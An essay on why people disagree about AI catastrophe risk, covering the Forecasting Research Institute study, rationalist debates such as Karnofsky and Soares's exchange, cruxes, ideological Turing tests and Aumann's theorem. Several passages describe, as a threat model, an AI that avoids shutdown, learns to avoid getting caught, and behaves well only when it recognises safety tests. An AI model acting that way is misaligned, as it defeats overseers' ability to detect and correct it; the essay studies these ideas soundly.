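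This was the question most likely to push the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates. But Riley thought there was only a 20% chance of that, and would otherwise rise to about 34%. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way, so the two will most likely end up further apart.

It is reasonable to listen to people whose judgment you trust, because a careful superforecaster who changes her mind has probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explains the result better than conformity does, but they didn't test it. Either way, when the two sides trust different people, a discovery that convinces one side's experts may not reach the other side.

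Sometimes the groups disagreed strongly about a prediction that wasn't a shared crux. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median skeptic gave it 2%, and every skeptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought that AI producing so much wealth would have to be under fairly good control. Both views appeared in both groups, so two people could argue about whether such growth would happen without noticing that they would draw opposite conclusions from it.

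### The next thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes and a longer period. The resulting survey covered extinction and also less extreme disasters, such as AI causing the population to halve or making people's lives miserable on average. These are the median chances that at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
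| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates are only ten percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the two sides disagree less over longer periods and a broader set of outcomes, but these two changes had different effects. Broadening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio of the concerned estimate to the skeptical one from about 170 to less than five, but widens the gap from about 20 percentage points to 27. The difference shrinks on both measures only when the period is also extended.

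The groups largely agree that very capable AI is coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagree about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045 and the median skeptic in 2450, with three skeptics answering "never."

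Some skeptics said that the last few percent of tasks might matter a lot and might need people for a long time. They also expected AI to master physical work more slowly than mental work, and thought that without physical abilities it would struggle to gain power over resources. They added that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or might find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave about a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without widespread use, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

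The groups disagreed even more about what goals AI would have. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.02%. Skeptics accepted that an AI could have such a goal, but thought that killing everyone would be the best way to achieve only a few of the goals it might have. Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to hunt down every one. Concerned participants replied that an AI could destroy people without hating them, while taking the resources they live on.

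Rosenberg and colleagues connect these disagreements to differences that go beyond AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which skeptics considered of little use for prediction. The two groups therefore seem to differ in their priors and in what they accept as evidence. Many skeptics would need to see an AI demonstrate dangerous abilities before giving much weight to an argument that the concerned group already found convincing.

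### Would other people respond in the same way?

FRI chose these people because they disagreed. Someone who finds both sides' arguments persuasive would probably have given a moderate estimate and wouldn't have qualified for the skeptical group. The study may therefore underestimate how much discussion would move people in the middle. It may also overestimate how well opponents usually understand each other, since FRI looked for people who were good at explaining themselves and working with others. With eleven people in each group, one or two different recruits could noticeably change a group's median.

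Skeptics also typically spent more than twice as long on the project as concerned participants, and only skeptics had assigned reading and sessions with outside experts. The study is therefore a better test of whether skeptics would become worried if they properly engaged with the case for AI risk than of whether concerned participants would become less worried if they properly engaged with the case against it. Skeptics might fairly say that nobody has tried as hard to test the second question. The eleven skeptics in this study don't seem to have become worried, at least not within its eight weeks.

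There was also no comparison group of people who followed the news but didn't take part. Without one, we can't tell whether the concerned group's median would have fallen from 25% to 20% anyway. It might even have risen without the discussions. According to Alexander, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and July 2023.

These participants also knew the arguments much better than many AI experts do. In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which skeptics in FRI's study listed among the other side's best arguments. Some of the rest may understand the idea, such as that a machine can't finish a job once it has been switched off, without knowing the name. But an expert who has never encountered the idea could change their mind on hearing it. We can't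 learn how often that would happen from the eleven skeptics, because FRI selected them for having low estimates and then gave them eight weeks to study the case against their view.

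## How have rationalist debates about AI risk used these exercises?

Rationalists have argued about AI in public since 2008, mostly without the pay, assigned reading or instructions on when to look for cruxes that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its participants. They developed double crux and have long recommended the ideological Turing test, so their best-known debates are a reasonable place to look for both. Four questions help in comparing these debates: whether either side restated the other's view, who judged the restatement, whether the two sides named a shared crux, and whether anyone reported changing their mind.

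### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a scenario people came to call "foom". They argued in a long series of blog posts, with guest posts by two other writers. Scott Alexander was one of the thousands of readers who followed the debate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he recalls that Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades, and each invention gives others something to build on.

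When Hanson and Yudkowsky held their AI-Foom debate in 2008, Caplan had not yet proposed his test and CFAR did not exist. Nobody required either man to restate the other's view to the other's satisfaction. A third person eventually wrote a full summary of both sides. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala in 2012 to summarize and analyze the debate. Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute, so one side chose the summarizer. Sotala had a draft ready that November.

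People continued to disagree about what Hanson had said. In a later discussion, someone recalled him claiming that power lies in human culture and that superintelligent machines couldn't outstrip the rest of humanity. Another participant replied that Hanson fully expects AI to improve itself, but more slowly than Yudkowsky expects and not all in one place. Anyone working from the recalled version would wrongly look for a crux in whether AI can improve itself at all.

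Yudkowsky later wrote that the AI systems of the 2010s had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued they would in his debate with Hanson. He learned this from watching the field rather than from Hanson's arguments. Hanson had expected slow progress, so this was hardly a concession to him.

### The 2021 conversations

In late 2021 MIRI set up chat channels in which Yudkowsky argued with several researchers who also worry about AI but are less pessimistic than he is. He first debated Richard Ngo, with Nate Soares moderating. As they talked, Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in a shared document where others could reply. This let Yudkowsky correct a misreading before the conversation built on it, which would have been hard in a series of blog posts. MIRI then published the transcripts nearly unedited.

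*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the last of these conversations, opens with summaries of the debate with Ngo and comments on them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, revised his summary and published it as *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022) in the Alignment Newsletter, which many people in the field read. The revised summary begins with the premises that people will very likely keep improving AI until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at nearly everything, and that either AI will then destroy the world or somebody will use an AI system for some drastic act that prevents this. Many optimists would reject the claim that these are the only two outcomes, so it was useful for Shah to state it at the start.

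It is less clear what Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of notes by an outside reader, says that Yudkowsky defended two ideas as useful descriptions of real systems: recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself, and consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their results. Ngo thought these ideas were wrong, or messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed, or at least not yet tested enough. These are three different objections, and a careful reader of the transcript still couldn't say which he meant. If Ngo thinks the ideas are wrong, he needs a strong reason to change his mind, but if he only thinks they are untested, a few successful predictions might be enough.

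MIRI records that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky ended their conversation by discussing near-term predictions about AI, which came closer to something both sides could check. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behavior. The newsletter's title suggests that optimists and pessimists still disagreed in January 2022.

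### Karnofsky restates Soares

Shah's question about new situations came up again a year later, between Soares and Holden Karnofsky. In *Truth and Advantage*, Soares (2023) published notes he had sent Karnofsky about a draft essay on measuring AI safety. The notes led to a long exchange on Slack about a difficulty that Soares thought Karnofsky's essays had left out. Karnofsky (2023) then summarized the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and the two revised the summary until both were reasonably happy with it. They probably spent longer on the summary than on the exchange. Karnofsky thought this made sense, because he often finds that trying to write a view down concisely reveals misunderstandings.

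They started from their shared view that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, pursues instrumentally convergent aims such as avoiding shutdown, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously terrible actions such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed on one way such an AI could arise. If developers keep rewarding an AI for impressive results that people couldn't achieve, they push it toward those aims. But they can punish only the terrible actions they notice, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught. Soares commented, "Seems broadly right to me!"

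Karnofsky and Soares disagreed about whether a safer method could produce an AI good enough to make real progress on alignment research. Karnofsky thought it might. Soares didn't rule it out, but he thought being that useful conflicted deeply with being safe, and that few people were taking the conflict seriously.

To make the disagreement specific, Karnofsky proposed a test case that he thought was on the safe side. Developers train a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 until it can do a top alignment researcher's work. They then give it about ten rounds of further training to act exactly like one such researcher, Alice. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe, since Alice doesn't do terrible things.

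Karnofsky also said how the answer would affect his views. If the method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would think humanity might get lucky with more realistic methods too. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think humanity needed a large advance, for instance in understanding what goes on inside these systems. This is Sabien's fourth step, in which people imagine each answer and check whether it would change their minds.

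He then restated why Soares expects even this AI to be dangerous. Early in training, the model can predict Alice from simple patterns, such as her favorite color or her habit of examining a network's neurons one after another. These patterns don't help once she faces a problem that nobody has faced before, such as how thousands of decoded neurons fit together. To predict her then, the model has to step back, ask what she is ultimately trying to achieve, and remove obstacles, as she does. It won't make useful progress unless it learns to do this, but learning it means acquiring general habits of pursuing goals, and the model's own reflection may then lead it to pursue a strange goal.

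The model also has to learn Alice's decency, and Soares thinks this is much harder. Alice doesn't murder strangers for money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world, because that would be a poor way to pursue the goal. So the model can predict her behavior without learning why she behaves well. Whether it has learned her decency will show only in situations far from its training. There, it will notice and correct mistakes in how it pursues goals, because those mistakes stop it from making progress, but it has no such reason to correct mistakes in its decency.

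Soares wrote "I broadly endorse this" about both parts of Karnofsky's restatement, adding that he would use some of the words differently. This is a good result for a restatement check, because Karnofsky had reconstructed a long argument that he only partly accepted, and Soares could have objected to any step. The exchange wasn't an ideological Turing test, because Karnofsky wrote as himself and Soares, the only judge, knew it.

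### A crux for part of the dispute

Karnofsky named two of his beliefs that conflict with this argument. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI reliably avoid terrible actions. He also thought an AI might do alignment research of any quality while being dumb in many other ways and hardly ever reconsidering its goals. He suspected the second belief mattered more, because without it he would find the first much less plausible.

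The claim that good alignment research requires that kind of reflection is close to a double crux for the narrow question of whether the imitation of Alice would be dangerous. Karnofsky would change his view a lot if he learned that the claim was true, and Soares should change his if he learned that it was false, because his argument depends on it.

But it isn't a double crux for whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Soares was about 85% confident in this argument and even more confident in catastrophe. He explained that this is only one of several separate ways he sees for things to go wrong. He could give up this argument and remain nearly as pessimistic, like the pessimist with six independent reasons. Karnofsky wasn't sure that the exchange had changed his estimate at all.

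He did report a smaller change. He hadn't understood this line of thought before, and he now considered it a plausible way for alignment to be very hard, even with training that looks harmless. He also found it much more reasonable than the more abstract arguments he had heard for the same conclusion. Without the restatement, he might have kept rejecting those weaker arguments.

### Where the exchange got stuck

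The discussion went less well when it turned to the source of Soares's confidence. Soares described an imaginary game in which one player suggests a way for the AI to go wrong after training, and the other answers that the training data would have corrected that fault. The first player then suggests a subtler fault, and so on. Soares said his intuitions came from playing both sides in his head. He admitted that the players make everything up and that it is hard to agree on whose claims are harder to believe. He suspected this was "a frustrating answer".

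Karnofsky restated this too, and Soares endorsed the restatement. But knowing that Soares had played the game didn't give Karnofsky the intuitions that came from playing it. He wrote that he didn't trust Soares to have thought about the question as well as Soares believed he had. He had also discussed similar topics with machine learning researchers, including Christiano, who seemed to him to understand the intuition and reject it. He described that as a huge judgment call, and said he wouldn't be surprised if they had misunderstood it.

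The write-up also contains no account by Soares of Karnofsky's view, though Karnofsky set out Soares's argument at length. The closest Soares came was to remark that people who hope the game goes the other way generally argue from ignorance instead of showing how it would go. Karnofsky spent only a few lines on his own positive view, which was about how creative intellectual work happens. A later reviewer of the post couldn't tell why he thought terrible actions would be easy to train away, and had to guess. The reviewer also objected that Karnofsky was relying on the AI to imitate Alice poorly enough to be safe but well enough to be useful, and doubted that any such middle zone exists. If Soares had tried to restate Karnofsky's view and Karnofsky had corrected him, some of the missing reasons might have come out.

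A commenter on Karnofsky's post traced a disagreement with Soares to different views of how research progresses. By the commenter's account, Soares thinks the slow part is noticing that one's ideas are wrong and letting go of them. The commenter thinks the slow part is finding ideas that are partly right among an enormous number of possibilities, and that competent researchers replace the wrong parts fairly quickly. People could look for evidence on this in the history of science, without waiting for more powerful AI.

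Karnofsky preferred to look at AI itself. He said Soares should become less confident if an AI trained by roughly the methods of the time, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributor to a good alignment paper. He listed about a dozen existing pieces of work and set the bar near the lower end of their quality. He would move toward Soares's view if AI systems were often lead authors of papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no alignment work of that kind. Soares doubted that this test would give a clear result, since many people had placed hope in alignment work he considered obviously hopeless. Karnofsky predicted that if he found a paper impressive and Soares didn't, each of them would feel vindicated.

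Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that by some date a silly AI has a 60% chance of producing genuine alignment research if Soares is wrong, and a 6% chance if he is right. If he saw such research and recognized it as genuine, his confidence that he is right should fall from 85% to 36%. Now suppose that an AI that produces no genuine research still has a 50% chance of producing work that merely looks impressive, and that nobody can tell the difference. The chance of seeing something impressive is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80% if he is wrong and 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.50 = 53% if he is right. Seeing it should lower his confidence only from 85% to 79%.

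### Two forecasts that agree until 2029

Karnofsky and Soares knew which question divided them, but another group looked for such a question in July 2025 and didn't find one. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The three later helped write a joint statement with others from both sides.

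Carlini then drafted a list of points the two sides agreed on, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. The piece also explains where the two sides disagree. Everyone could edit those explanations, which gave each side a kind of check on how its views were restated.

This probably made the descriptions fairer. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a separate rebuttal from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group attributed to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that controlling AI is enough to mitigate the risk, even without aligning it. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say only that alignment is helpful and that other ways of controlling AI will help manage its effects. The rebuttal may be a fair reading of their original article, and they may have softened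 their position when writing with their opponents. But someone who had read only the rebuttal would have been surprised by how much the two sides agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

The statement is built around "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until it exists, even the *AI 2027* authors think AI will be broadly a normal technology. If someone builds and deploys it within the next decade, even Narayanan and Kapoor think things will not be normal at all. In Sabien's terms, A is the claim that AI will abruptly transform the world within a decade, and B is the claim that strong AGI will arrive in that time. The two sides disagree about B, and both accept "if B, then A"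 and "if not B, then not A". (The *AI 2027* authors add that AI might stop being normal slightly before strong AGI arrives.)

This fits Sabien's conditions better than METR's question did in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. But it also nearly restates A, which is what Sabien's reader had complained about. A machine that does everything people do, more cheaply, would obviously change the world, so neither side concedes much by saying so. It also can't much help people who need to prepare, because they would have to wait for strong AGI to find out who was right.

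The two sides therefore need a crux of B, and the statement contains a good candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor think a company would need repeated contact with the real world to build strong AGI, and couldn't do it in the laboratory by making language models larger. They think this need limits how fast anyone can go. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Both sides could watch whether a company that had automated its research was still slowed by the need for real-world contact. Narayanan and Kapoor have already written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* forecast should likewise seem less likely if AI takes over all of the research and progress hardly speeds up.

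A reader of the statement asked about an intermediate case in which, by 2027, AI does 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research but people still have to supply the creative ideas. The reader wanted to know whether the *AI 2027* authors would expect an explosion of progress in that case, and what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors had said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures early.

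### How much did they agree on?

The workshop's failure is less surprising given how similar the two sides' short-term predictions were. All the authors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did when they wrote, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. A search for disagreements about the next three years was therefore likely to find very little.

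Some of the agreement is also weaker than it looks. The authors all thought it possible that AI would match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also said none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. Like Sherman Kent's analysts, they may have agreed on a phrase while having very different odds in mind. If each author had written down a probability, they might have found the disagreement the workshop was meant to identify.

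Since publishing *AI 2027* in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had moved their median dates later by two to four years. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and didn't mention anything Narayanan or Kapoor had said.

The two sides agreed on a good deal of policy. They wanted independent auditors to evaluate AI systems, and they didn't want current AI to have autonomous control of nuclear weapons or other critical systems. They also thought very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. This supports the suggestion by Hanania's commenter that people can give quite different probabilities and still want similar precautions. But the two sides chose measures that seemed sensible in any future, and they didn't discuss whether to halt or slow AI development. A halt would sacrifice a lot if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, so the difference in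 probability would matter much more to that decision.

### What people mean by "crux"

People who argue about AI often use "crux" for any important question. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* divides the question of whether AI will improve quickly or slowly into four "cruxes", such as whether AI progress will speed up further AI progress. This is a useful outline of the subject, but two people like Petra and Omar could disagree strongly about one of these questions even if it isn't a crux for either of them.

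Even a disagreement over specific numbers may not be a crux. In one discussion, Christiano expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total AI investment, depending on how severe the risk looked, while Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture expected 1% to 5%. But Alfour cared more about whether anyone could turn money and time into useful alignment research, so he could have accepted Christiano's figure and stayed almost as worried.

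People also use the term "ideological Turing test" loosely. Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Test* defines it much as Caplan did, and none of the debates above was a test of that kind. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* page collects a dozen posts, including the results of a test about vegetarianism. None of the posts' titles mentions a test between pessimists and optimists about AI.

More often, someone in an argument says, "You couldn't pass my ideological Turing test," as a reproach, without anyone having run a test. The speaker is the only judge, knows whose words are being judged, and has set no standard for passing. The complaint may well be justified, and it can give the other person a reason to try again, but it can also be a way to avoid answering a critic. Karnofsky and Soares handled the same complaint more usefully. Soares said that Karnofsky had left out an important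 difficulty, Karnofsky tried to describe it, and Soares told him whether he had succeeded.

### Should they do it in public?

An admirer of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who introduced the term "adversarial collaboration", has called for a public one on AI risk. The proposal was for a leading safety researcher and someone who thinks the risk is small to write something together, to show outsiders where the two sides disagree and help each coauthor see their own blind spots. The admirer also mentioned that a well-known coauthor would make fears about extinction seem more legitimate. That benefits only people who share those fears, and a skeptic could reasonably refuse because of it.

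Readers of the proposal expected the skeptic to be hard to find. Most people who think the risk is tiny don't care enough to spend months on it, and those who do can't speak for the others. LeCun and Hanson, for example, are unworried for different reasons. Effort was also uneven in the actual debates. MIRI created the channels for the 2021 conversations, and a colleague of Yudkowsky's moderated them. Most of his opponents there were also worried about AI, as is Karnofsky. Of the people in these four cases, only Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from well outside that circle.

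Adversarial collaborations are also hard to finish. A blog ran a contest for them in 2019, and many of the teams dropped out. Kahneman and one of his opponents could not agree for eight years, even though they had real experiments to argue over. People who argue about AI often have only thought experiments like Soares's game.

An audience can make people less candid. Someone who names a crux in public shows hostile readers where to attack, and someone who concedes a point may see it quoted for years. One reader welcomed the joint statement for "removing ammunition" from people who say that experts disagree too much to justify caution. The reader meant this kindly, but an author who expects readers to look for ammunition has a reason to concede less. Karnofsky and Soares talked privately and published only what both had reviewed. The joint statement also grew out of private conversations.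 The participants in both cases wanted to understand each other, so they might have done equally well in public, but publishing afterwards gave outsiders most of the benefit at less risk to the participants.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarized arguments into concrete strategies. They start from what humanity would need to benefit from AI, including enough stability between rival powers. Pessimists and optimists could agree on a goal like that without settling how likely a catastrophe is, but they would still have to decide how much to give up for it.

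The four cases compare like this:

| Case | Did either side restate the other's view? | Who judged? | Shared crux? | Reported change of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | A third person summarized both sides in 2012 | Readers, informally | None named as such | Yudkowsky later said AI had advanced faster than he had argued |
| MIRI conversations, 2021 | Yes, in running summaries and Shah's newsletter | Participants, in their comments | Several candidates, including whether "consequentialism" describes real systems | The two camps still disagreed in January 2022 |
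| Karnofsky and Soares, 2022–23 | Karnofsky restated Soares's view | Soares | Nearly: whether good alignment research requires reflection on goals | Karnofsky, in part |
| Asterisk joint statement, 2025 | Both, in a text they edited together | All the authors | Yes, but hard to check early: whether strong AGI arrives within a decade | Three authors had moved their dates later, citing events and a better model |

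## If both sides understand each other and still disagree, must their values differ?

Karnofsky restated Soares's argument well enough for Soares to endorse it, and they went on disagreeing about how safe an imitation of Alice would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups discussed AI risk for eight weeks and stayed far apart. When people seem to understand each other and still disagree, it is tempting to conclude that they must want different things. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

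1. Both sides can pass each other's ideological Turing tests.
2. Anyone who passes fully understands the other side.
3. People who fully understand each other have all the same relevant evidence.
4. People who have the same evidence and reason well agree on the facts.
5. So if two such people still disagree, their values must differ.

If the premises were true of the Institute's groups, and both groups reasoned well, they would have ended up agreeing on the facts. Instead, they disagreed about a probability, which is an estimate of what will happen regardless of what anyone wants. So either at least one premise is false of them or somebody reasoned badly. Values can distort an estimate, as when someone whose salary depends on AI finds it hard to believe that AI is dangerous, but that person isn't reasoning well. At best, the argument works for people who agree on the probabilities and still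 disagree about what to do.

The first two premises are doubtful. None of the best-known debates about AI risk included a test with hidden impostors, and a person can pass such a test by reciting arguments without seeing why they are persuasive. Even if both sides had passed and did understand each other, the other two premises would still fail.

### Evidence you can't hand over

Suppose a researcher has spent ten years trying to make AI systems behave and has watched hundreds of promising fixes fail. She tells an optimist, "These fixes tend to work until the system meets something new." He understands her reason and can explain and defend it as she would, but he doesn't have her evidence. He hasn't seen the failures, and she can't list them for him because she has forgotten most of them and kept only a feeling for which ideas will fail.

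Her feeling could also be mistaken, perhaps because she remembers failures better than successes. He has no easy way to check, and Karnofsky had the same trouble with Soares's imaginary game.

Some evidence stays private for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report. But even sharing all the evidence that is easy to share may not resolve a disagreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, observe that decision-makers often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile after they have been thoroughly briefed on all the "easily communicable facts" and had a chance to discuss them.

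The optimist could treat the researcher's feeling as evidence, and the more he trusts it, the more it should change his estimate. In an invented example, Oliver gives a 5% chance to B, the claim that AI trained by present methods will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Paula tells him that, after years of research, B seems obvious to her. If he thinks B would seem obvious to her 90% of the time if it were true and 9% of the time if it were false, he should raise his estimate to 34%.

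Now suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that her feeling is worthless as evidence, because B would seem obvious to her 90% of the time whether or not it was true. Then the chance of her having the feeling if B is false is the average of 9% and 90%, or 49.5%. Her feeling is now less than twice as likely if B is true as if it is false, so he should raise his probability for B only to about 9%, even though she has told him exactly the same thing as before.

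### Why rational people might have to agree

The premise that people with the same evidence agree on the facts is close to what philosophers call the Uniqueness Thesis, the view that a given body of evidence makes only one attitude toward a claim fully rational. A well-known theorem seems to go further, because it implies that some people must agree even when their evidence differs.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and the probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. In the strict sense used here, something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The proof also assumes that both people update their beliefs by the rules of probability and that this, too, is common knowledge.

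Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, uses a simple case to show why an opinion can carry so much information. A person is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Paula learns the person's sex and Oliver learns the person's age. If the person is an old woman, Paula is certain that the person is a woman, while Oliver gives this a 50% chance. They can disagree because Oliver doesn't yet know Paula's probability. Once she announces it, he becomes certain too, without hearing how she knows.

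The proof is short. Let S be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Paula's own information divides S into groups of possibilities that she can't tell apart, G₁, G₂ and so on. It is common knowledge that she gives the event A the probability q, so she must give it q whichever group she is in. Therefore

P(A | S) = P(G₁ | S) × q + P(G₂ | S) × q + … = q,

because the probabilities of the groups add up to 1. By the same reasoning, Oliver's probability also equals P(A | S). Since they started with the same P, they now give A the same probability. If they had started with different priors, Paula would have one P and Oliver another, and the two results could differ.

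If there are only finitely many possibilities, people who meet these conditions will eventually agree just by taking turns announcing their probabilities, without exchanging reasons. Aaronson proved that the number of messages they need to come close to agreeing depends on how close they want to get, not on how much they know.

In their conversation, though, each person's best guess at the other's next estimate should be their own latest estimate, so neither could predict whose would be higher. Aaronson remarks that hardly any disagreement in history has looked like this. For example, a pessimist who says "20%" to an optimist knows that the optimist's next number will be lower.

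### What a pass leaves open

An ideological Turing test doesn't establish any of the theorem's conditions.

Passing an Ideological Turing Test doesn't show that someone shares the other side's prior. To pass as an optimist, Paula may reason from an optimist's prior for an hour and then go back to her own. Her pass shows only that she knows what that prior is and what follows from it.

The test also doesn't make anyone's probabilities common knowledge, because the participants answer as the other side would. This is the easiest gap to close, since they can tell each other their real estimates afterward.

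Establishing that both people are rational is harder. Someone who can reproduce a line of reasoning may still be bad at weighing evidence. People who doubt each other's rationality can keep disagreeing even when they have all the information they need to agree. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov gave participants in an experiment a record of the earlier rounds. Participants who trusted the others' reasoning as much as their own could have worked out from the record what everyone else knew, and should then have agreed. A sizable minority continued to hold opposing views.

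Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, has a theoretical result that suggests the same answer. *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) considers two people who share a prior but can't do all the calculations that perfect reasoning requires. If their estimates pass some simple consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a question only if they also disagree about how large their errors are on average. Two people who start out arguing about AI can therefore find that they are divided over which of them makes bigger mistakes.

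Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, suspect that most lasting disagreements arise because each person assumes from the start that they reason better than others, while disapproving of the same assumption in anyone else. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

Cowen and Hanson think Aumann's conclusion survives if most of his assumptions are relaxed. For instance, people who are only nearly certain of each other's honesty should still nearly agree. But relaxing the assumption of common priors makes a big difference. Lederman is less convinced that the other assumptions can be relaxed safely. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, he constructs cases in which two people have the same prior, update correctly, have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, and still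 disagree. In some of these cases, they share a prior, but what that prior is isn't common knowledge. Real people can't write down their own priors, so they are surely in that position.

### Should everyone have the same prior?

One could reply that two rational people ought to have the same prior, in which case a difference in priors is a mistake that somebody should correct. Aaronson finds an argument for this in Cowen and Hanson's paper. You might have been born as someone else, so being you is a fact you have learned about the world. Everything that makes you different then counts as evidence rather than as part of your prior. Without that evidence, you and your opponent should have the same prior.

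This is good advice for Paula if she is an alarmist only because her friends are. But it doesn't identify the shared starting point. She may think that anyone who set aside their upbringing would start with what happened to other animals when humans surpassed them, while Oliver may think they would start with the history of technology. Both could accept the argument without coming any closer to agreement.

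Al-Najjar and Uhlig (2026), in *Rational Disagreement*, describe one way rational people can keep disagreeing even when objective information is widely available. The people in their model correctly predict the overall distribution of outcomes but disagree about which individuals will do better than others. Similarly, Paula and Oliver might agree that one in twenty serious warnings about a new technology comes true but disagree about whether the warning about AI will.

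They can also disagree about what a piece of evidence means. Suppose, in another invented example, that Oliver and Paula both think there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous goal, and the model then passes a month of safety tests. Both think a safe model would pass 95% of the time. Oliver thinks a dangerous one would pass only 30% of the time, so he lowers his estimate to 24%. Paula thinks a dangerous model would recognize the purpose of the tests and behave, passing 90% of the time, so she lowers hers only to 49%.

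Each of them could state the other's reasoning perfectly. Paula knows why Oliver finds the result reassuring, but she doesn't give it the same weight. Running the tests for another year might not help, because they would disagree about every new result in the same way.

In many simpler cases, seeing more data leads people to agree. But *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) shows that two people with different priors may never agree, even after seeing the same endless series of observations, if they are unsure how to interpret it. With some kinds of uncertainty, this holds even when they are almost sure how to read the evidence. Paula and Oliver would need a different sort of test, such as one the model couldn't recognize as a test.

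### What you learn when both sides pass

Suppose two people disagree about whether to halt AI development, and you know nothing else about them. You think the main cause is misunderstanding, different priors or different values, and you give each a one in three chance. Then you learn that each has passed the other's ideological Turing test and that they still disagree.

If the two sides had mainly misunderstood each other, at least one would probably have failed the Ideological Turing Test, or they would have cleared up the misunderstanding while preparing for it. The chance that both would pass and still disagree is then perhaps 10%. People with different priors or different values can easily understand each other and go on disagreeing, so the chance is perhaps 80% in each of those cases. All these numbers are invented.

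| Main cause | Before | Chance that both pass and still disagree | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 33% | 10% | 6% |
| Different priors | 33% | 80% | 47% |
| Different values | 33% | 80% | 47% |

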